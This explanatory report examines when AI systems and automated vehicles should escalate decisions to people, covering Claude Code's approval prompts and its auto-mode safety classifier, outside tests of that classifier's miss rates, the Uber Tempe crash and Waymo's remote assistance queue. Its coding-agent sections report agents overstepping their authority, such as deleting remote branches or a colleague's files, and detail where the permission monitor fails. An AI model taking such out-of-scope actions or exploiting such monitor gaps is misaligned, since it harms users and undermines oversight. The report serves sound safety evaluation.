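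Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a theory of when a person and a machine make a good pair and tested it on 4,800 noisy photographs. Their method combines both answers to every picture instead of choosing who decides. Either way, the partners should be similarly accurate and make their mistakes on different cases. Their mistakes usually did fall on different cases, and the correlation between a person's and a machine's judgements was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people. The benefit of this lower correlation disappears if one partner is much less accurate.

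People and AI often differ widely in skill, and combining them often produces worse results than using the better one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by about a third of a standard deviation. Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI. Results were better in experiments where people and AI divided the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

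Routing by confidence can work well when the reviewer is clearly the stronger judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a very cheap AI judge decided which of two answers was better and sent the cases it was unsure about to GPT-6. It escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs. Together, the two judges were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The method was less reliable when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one, because the cheap judge was more often sure of a wrong verdict. On those pairs, the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

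### Errors the judge is sure about

An uncertainty trigger can't escalate a case if the model has no measurable doubt about it. Requiring less doubt for review eventually brings in such cases, but it also brings in most of the correct answers with the same confidence. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either.

Running the model again may not help. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that language models make some errors with high certainty even on questions they can answer correctly, and repeat those errors across different settings. The wording of an answer is also a weak sign of whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, and spontaneous hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute the problem partly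 to how developers train and test models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher if it guesses.

The type of case may be a better guide to when to escalate than the AI's confidence. In the tutor conversations, people caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as attempts to get a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed. A rule could send all suspected manipulation to people, however confident the AI is. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results of a small test, so it needs checking on new conversations. People may also resist the AI's warnings. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who worked with an inaccurate lie detector disagreed with it more when it called a statement deceptive than when it called one truthful, and they generally disagreed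 more with its accusations when it was more confident.

Organisations can at least estimate how many confident errors they have. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, warn that checking mostly low-confidence answers gives a distorted picture, and recommend drawing a random sample at every level of confidence. In their simulations, 200 checks estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 points when the checks were divided in proportion to the number of answers at each level, and 4.6 points when they were divided equally. In Jain's fact-checking study, a random sample of 100 verdicts above the threshold would have contained about eight errors. Checking that sample would have shown the team how often the judge fails when it is confident, but would have left about 117 errors among the unchecked verdicts.

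## Coding agents, approval prompts and automatic checks

In the fact-checking studies, people saw only the cases an AI judge was unsure about. Someone using a coding agent may instead have to approve almost everything it does. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a language model that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer until it has finished a task. The company keeps a log of times the agent went too far. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote server.

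Suppose a user tells Claude Code to "clean up my old branches", meaning the copies on her own computer, and it is about to delete the team's copies as well. With approval prompts, Claude Code shows her the delete command and waits for her to approve it. It can also ask which copies she means, if it notices that the request is unclear. With automatic checks, which Anthropic calls auto mode, a separate model reviews the command and blocks it if it looks harmful or goes beyond what she asked for.

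Approval prompts were the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began switching most of its subscription plans to auto mode. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Prompts that users stop reading

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may still be reading the prompts, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. Anthropic contrasts this with the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Users reject 39% of those, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them.

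But a plan lets users disagree with how the agent will do the job, whereas an approval prompt only lets them allow or refuse one step. Plans also give users more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that prompts for single commands, the most common kind, show users the least, while plans and previews of file changes show the most.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

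Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who hadn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many such problems they hear about and how many prompts they approve without close review.

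Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from a terminal had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do in 31. Some cases involved both.

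### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a command they ought to refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same 1,053 commands to auto mode.

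The testers stopped 13.6% of them and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both, the testers would have added only six to the 937 that auto mode stopped.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than track one person's attention over time. Alert fatigue would produce this drop, but it can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Showing fewer prompts would therefore probably not be enough.

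The testers knew the study was evaluating them, though not on what, which if anything should have made them more careful. But they weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to stop a destructive command than a developer whose own database it would delete. The 13.6% is probably too low for such a developer, but nobody knows by how much.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. It doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

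People did much better in an experiment with few prompts and plain wording. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these out-of-scope actions. An unwanted purchase is easier to recognise than a dangerous line of code, so the wording of the prompts may account for only part of the difference.

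### Questions from the agent

An agent that stops to ask a question doesn't need the user to watch every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often this happens in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as tasks became harder, but less often than the agent asked, and their interruptions rose more slowly. The study used Claude to sort the reasons for a sample of stops and interruptions. These were the most common:

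| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
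| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. However, it warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and ask needless questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. Some stops also have little to do with doubt, since an agent without a password can't continue however sure it is of the next step.

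The study counts the agent's questions but doesn't check whether they were needed, or how often the agent guessed wrongly without asking. The best clue to missed questions is that users supplied context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. The agent could presumably have asked first in some of these cases.

Independent evidence is less encouraging. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to make public, most of them with Claude Code. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns and objected to their output in another 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting that it didn't work. These developers are early adopters and may be more demanding than most. *CONTRA* (2026) reports an F1 score of only 9.63% for Claude Code on a benchmark of coding tasks that call for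 clarification, where 100% would mean asking every necessary question and no others.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts and more on watching. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic suggests that these users are still supervising the agent but step in only when something goes wrong. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more intervention. Even if Anthropic is right, watching works only while somebody is at the screen, and some commands cause damage before anyone can react.

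### A second model that reviews each action

Auto mode replaces the user's click with a decision by a separate model, called a classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. For a command that might do harm, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards approval. The classifier checks the command against a list of more than 20 kinds of forbidden action, such as destroying data or sending it to outsiders, and considers whether the user authorised it. Under its rules, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

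The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier quickly decides whether to block the action, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it rereads the same material and reasons about it before making a final decision. Anthropic measured false flags on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached.

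| | Ordinary actions wrongly flagged | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first stage alone would have stopped about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second stage reduced that to about 40. But the second stage can only clear actions the first has flagged, so it can't catch anything the first let through, and it adds a miss whenever it wrongly clears an action. In effect, Anthropic accepted about ten more misses per 100 overreaching actions to remove 95% of the false flags.

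The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was.

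When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. The user usually isn't notified. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If there is no user to ask, it shuts down instead. A false flag therefore usually makes the agent retry once without interrupting the user. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

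Vorwerck also describes a tool that brought people in sooner. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had built it so that a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a colleague on Slack. He gave it up when auto mode came out.

Auto mode is a risk trigger that doesn't depend on how sure the agent is, so it can stop an agent that is confidently wrong. But it isn't meant to catch mistakes that do no immediate damage, such as 500 lines of code for a feature nobody wanted. Such mistakes are common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, compared with 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Fifty-seven percent wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

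Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model grade the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, auto mode's percentage will be lower even if it prevents no serious harm.

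### Tests by outside researchers

Auto mode looks much worse on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 software maintenance requests that didn't fully specify what it was allowed to change. In this April test, auto mode as a whole missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. Its classifier missed 70.3% of those it reviewed and wrongly flagged 31.9% of permitted actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the very different workload.

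In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests to test newer versions of Claude Code, along with OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's check blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In one of these tasks, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of job tickets without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but nothing available to the agent or the check indicated this. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions by the three agents, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had found while working.

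The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rules stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% is higher than the 13 in 24 from the first run because the check's decisions vary between passes. In three passes through the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16. The products can't be ranked from this table because each product checked its own agent's actions. Stating the rules reduced both kinds of error in all three products, but using a stronger checking model did not reliably help. When the agents started the tasks over with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

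These rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions seldom are. Still, the result shows that the agent needed information from the user. The check could estimate how much damage a deletion would do, but it couldn't determine whose files she meant. A question at the start would have settled that in a few seconds, so an agent in auto mode still needs to notice when a request is unclear.

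Codex's results show that a risk trigger can override a limit the user has set. Its check rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. With the rules stated, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

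*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which an agent could do harm while carrying out an ordinary request. The agent did harm in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when every command ran without approval. In a separate set of tasks, auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe ones. Both the agent and the classifier in this test were other companies' models, so the results may not apply to auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

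Auto mode's miss rate ranges from 11% in the tester study to 81% in the April test. The dangerous commands in the tester study were obvious from their text, whereas in the April test's ambiguous tasks, the same command could be allowed or forbidden depending on an unwritten rule. Anthropic's 52 cases of real overreach fall between the two and are probably closest to what an ordinary user would face.

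### When the user is asked again

An automatic check might make people more attentive, because the few prompts they still see are more likely to matter. Yan's experiment tested this idea directly. For one group of 44 participants, a model had reviewed the 18 actions beforehand. It let eight harmless ones through and escalated ten to the participant: all seven that went beyond the task and three that did not need escalating.

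Participants still approved 46% of the seven actions, slightly more than the 40% among people who were asked about every action. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most people allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and may have been glad of it. Excluding that call, the group with the filter still approved 40% of the rest. The prompts described each action in the same neutral words for both groups, so the wording gave no warning that an action went beyond the task. A prompt that gave the model's reason for escalating might have worked better, but Yan didn't test one.

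A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When they were then asked about overreaching actions under those rules, they approved 67% of them. Participants had manually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

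Anthropic still recommends that users carefully review the agent's actions themselves, rather than rely on auto mode, when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when Claude Code is working on live infrastructure, and the Nuro engineer does the same before Claude Code sends colleagues comments on their code. Manual review performed worst in Anthropic's own experiment, but these engineers work under better conditions than the testers did. They have chosen a few sessions to watch closely, they know the systems involved, and they will have to deal with the consequences if they approve the wrong command.

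## Self-driving cars that called for help too late or too often

A coding agent can wait for an answer before it deletes a file, but a car travelling at 45 miles an hour keeps approaching the hazard while it waits. Stopping avoids the hazard but may block the road. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car alerted its operator a fifth of a second before it hit someone. In San Francisco in 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for help faster than the company's staff could answer them, and some waited at junctions.

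### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

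| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
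| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency but held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore recorded a series of objects that seemed to be standing still or travelling alongside the car, rather than one woman moving steadily across the road.

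When the software detected the emergency, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car braked. It alerted the operator only if that braking could not prevent the crash, in which case it also slowed gradually.

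The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour, and braked only afterwards.

### A sign of uncertainty that set off no alert

The repeated changes of classification were a usable measure of uncertainty. Uber could have programmed the car to chime whenever an object on the road changed classification twice. In this case, the chime would have sounded 4.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the car could still have stopped if the operator had braked fully by about two seconds before impact, so the chime would have given her roughly two seconds to look up, see the woman and brake.

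This might not have been enough. Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the software was disengaging. But that response shows an alert could get her attention, and even a late response to a chime would have given her more time to brake than she had.

The number of false escalations under this rule would have depended on how often the software also changed its classification of harmless objects. But a needless chime does much less harm than a needless emergency stop, so under the cost rule from the first section, Uber could have alerted the operator on much weaker evidence than it required for braking. Too many chimes would eventually have caused alert fatigue.

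The car also had a risk trigger, Volvo's factory-fitted safety system, which could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver had done nothing, the car would have avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but other tests also support the system's ability to brake for pedestrians.

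### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to watch the road and the software. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising operators weakly and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. The woman's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, also contributed, as did Arizona's limited oversight of testing.

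The NTSB concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, but it seldom checked the video from its operator-facing cameras.

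Replacing the inattentive operator would therefore not have fixed the problem. Like the testers who approved dangerous commands, she had a job that rarely required action. Uber relied on her to notice the exceptions, although its software had recorded signs of trouble several seconds before she looked up.

Uber later removed the one-second delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then its tests were limited to 25 miles an hour, so the result may not hold at 45.

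### What Waymo's remote staff do

When one of Waymo's driverless taxis meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a request to a remote assistance agent, who answers a question or suggests a path. The car's software decides whether to use the advice and still does the driving. Agents take requests from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars, and most exchanges last only seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars.

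A few agents can support many cars because most requests don't need an answer. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff and published Waymo's reply along with those of Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving trucks, and others. Waymo wrote that its cars may ask for advice even when they can confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

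Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early operations, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

### The San Francisco power cut

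On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator, the first traffic lights went dark around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

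Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. It also wrote that over 1,500 taxis had stalled, but Waymo's filing shows that this is close to the number of stops, not the number of cars. Some of those stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or erratic driving by other people.

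These figures don't show how many requests were false escalations. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, which suggests they could often cross without help. But some crossed with an agent's confirmation, and Waymo says an expert would have to review each stop to be certain whether the car needed help.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo's management decided how many agents to employ and when to suspend the service. But the cars' design also mattered, because it made them wait at a junction for a person to answer.

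### Why simultaneous requests overwhelm reviewers

A small team can serve a large fleet if the cars need help at different times. Suppose ten agents support 200 cars. Each car asks for help once every 20 minutes, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer. The agents receive about ten requests a minute and can answer 20. If the requests are independent, more than ten cars need help at the same moment only about 1% of the time, so cars rarely have to wait.

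Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask for help after five minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the agents would receive 40 requests a minute, twice as many as they can answer. A queue builds up until the cars spend so much time waiting that they send only 20 requests a minute. Each car then drives for five minutes and waits for about five, so about half the fleet is stopped at any time. Requests per minute of driving have risen fourfold, but the delay has risen tenfold, from 30 seconds to five minutes.

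Stopped cars can lengthen the queue by causing traffic jams that lead other cars to ask for help. Some of Waymo's taxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that staff may then need to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

A threshold that works on an ordinary day can therefore be too low in a power cut. The cost rule includes waiting time in the burden of a review, so the burden rises with the queue. A car with only slight doubt should ask when an agent is free but not when hundreds of other cars are waiting. The requests also have a common cause, so agents asked about each junction separately answer much the same question repeatedly.

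### What Waymo changed

Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there don't treat each dark traffic light as an isolated problem and ask for confirmation less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark lights also sets off an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

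Another safeguard is to give the car a safe action to take when no one answers. Aurora says its trucks would then do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. A taxi stuck at a crowded junction may have nowhere to go, so it would need to take that action before reaching the junction.

In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses Waymo's taxi service, asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a larger service area in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco power cut. CPUC staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles oversees whether the cars operate safely on the road. That department was developing rules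 for remote staff, according to CBT News.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether Waymo now has enough agents. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help, and that he asked the federal road safety agency to investigate. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October. With 70 agents, that would be about 57 to 64 cars each, although Waymo may have hired more agents. The company says its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves, but a lower average doesn't show how many will request it at once in the next power cut.

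More agents would shorten the queue, but agents can still give wrong answers. An NTSB investigation cited in Markey's report found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Marking a whole region as blacked out carries a different risk, because a mistake can affect every car there at once. The cars also still need to recognise exceptions, such as the junctions where police officers directed traffic during the San Francisco power cut. Treating the dark light as a four-way stop could have been wrong there.

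## Setting the threshold when reviewers are few and tire

During the San Francisco power cut, a threshold that had worked at noon was too low by five o'clock, because each request for help joined a longer queue. The burden of a review and the reviewer's error rate both depend on how many cases arrive and how many of them are real problems, but the cost rule from the first section treats both as fixed.

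### What each case measured

| Case | Who would have had to notice | What fired the trigger | False escalations | Missed escalations | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture labelling | The worker | AI's top score below 0.717 | Not reported | Not reported | Worker's answer counted; accuracy rose from 77% to 87% |
| Nottingham wards | The nurse | Warning score of five or more, if a nurse passed it on | 42% of reviews changed nothing | Unknown | A doctor reviewed the patient |
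| German breast screening | The radiologist | High cancer score after a "normal" verdict | About 10 in 11 alerts | Unknown | Radiologist reconsidered; 204 cancers found |
| Kitchen robot | The user | No single action left above the cut-off | 29 to 42 of every 67 requests | Up to 13% of runs | User chose; right plans rose from 62% to 87% |
| GPT-5.4 with facts missing | The model | Its own choice to ask | Not reported | 77% of gaps in database tasks | Simulated human supplied the fact |
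| AI fact-checker | A reader of its verdicts | Low agreement between runs | 60% of escalations | In the follow-up, 76 of 85 correctable errors | Raters' vote replaced the AI's verdict |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user | A second model judged the action harmful or unauthorised | 0.4% of ordinary actions | 17% of 52 overreaching actions | Agent usually retried without asking the user |
| Uber test car | The operator | Permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash | Not reported | Alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | Operator had no time to stop |
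| Waymo taxis | Nobody on board | Doubt at a dark traffic light | Unknown | Unknown | Some cars waited at the junction for an answer |

Few of these percentages are comparable. The ward and fact-checking figures for false escalations are shares of the cases that reached a person, while auto mode's 0.4% is a share of all ordinary actions. "False" also has several meanings. A Nottingham review counts as needless here if the doctor didn't change the treatment, although a doctor who rules out sepsis has done something useful. A German alert counts as false if no cancer diagnosis followed. The robot's figures come from deliberately ambiguous instructions.

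Missed escalations are even harder to count, because researchers need to know both the right answer and the reviewer's answer on cases that nobody escalated. The follow-up to the fact-checking study had both answers for such cases.

### How rare dangers fill a queue with false flags

Auto mode's low rate of false flags can still produce a queue with many false flags. The table shows a hypothetical case in which an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and every flag goes to a person instead of back to the agent. It uses the error rates that Anthropic measured for its quick first filter and for the full two-stage check.

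| Check | Dangerous actions flagged | Ordinary actions flagged | Share of flags that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter (8.5% false flags, 6.6% misses) | 93 of 100 | 842 of 9,900 | 10% |
| Both stages (0.4% false flags, 17% misses) | 83 of 100 | 40 of 9,900 | 68% |

These counts are only illustrative, because the 1% is an assumption and the two kinds of error rate come from different test sets. If only ten of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about one in six flags from the full check would identify a dangerous action, and one in 92 from the first filter. Cases that need action are often rare in other settings too. In the Nottingham unit, 396 of 35,991 sets of out-of-hours observations (1.1%) led to a change in treatment.

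The first filter catches ten more dangerous actions than the full check but adds about 810 reviews, or roughly 80 for each extra catch. With a perfect reviewer, the extra reviews are worthwhile if a dangerous action costs more than 80 times as much as a review, as the loss of a company's database surely would. But this calculation holds only if someone who reads 935 flags, nine in ten of them harmless, is as careful as someone who reads 123.

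### More cases than reviewers can take

An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can rank the day's cases by the expected saving from a review and send reviewers the highest-ranked cases until their time runs out. The threshold is then the expected saving of the last case sent. In the 1,000-case example from the first section, 100 cases were worth reviewing. If supervisors can handle only 60 of them, each of the other 40 has an expected error cost of 80, compared with 20 for a review, including the reviewer's own mistakes. The shortage therefore costs 60 per unreviewed case, or 2,400 in total, which the organisation can compare with the cost of another supervisor.

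Bondi and colleagues set a limit of this kind for photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They hand an image to a person when its score lies between two thresholds. A program tries many pairs of thresholds on past images and keeps the pair that gives the highest accuracy without exceeding the limit. With 1% of images handed over, people would look at about 1,000 a month instead of 109,000, and spend at most three hours instead of 302.

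The AI was right on 57.7% of the images it handed over and 97.8% of those it kept, so the thresholds were sensible. But it kept nearly all of the roughly 150,000 test images, including about 3,300 it got wrong, and handed over only about 550 that it got wrong. When reviews are this scarce, most errors never reach a reviewer, however well the designer sets the thresholds.

Sorting a day's cases works only if they can wait until the end of the day. A live service has to set its threshold in advance, and a threshold that would keep reviewers busy every minute is too low. A reviewer who needs six minutes per case on average can finish ten an hour. If cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of six minutes when five cases arrive per hour. At nine per hour the wait is 54 minutes, and at nine and a half it is nearly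 two hours. Designers should leave reviewers some slack or let the threshold rise as the queue grows.

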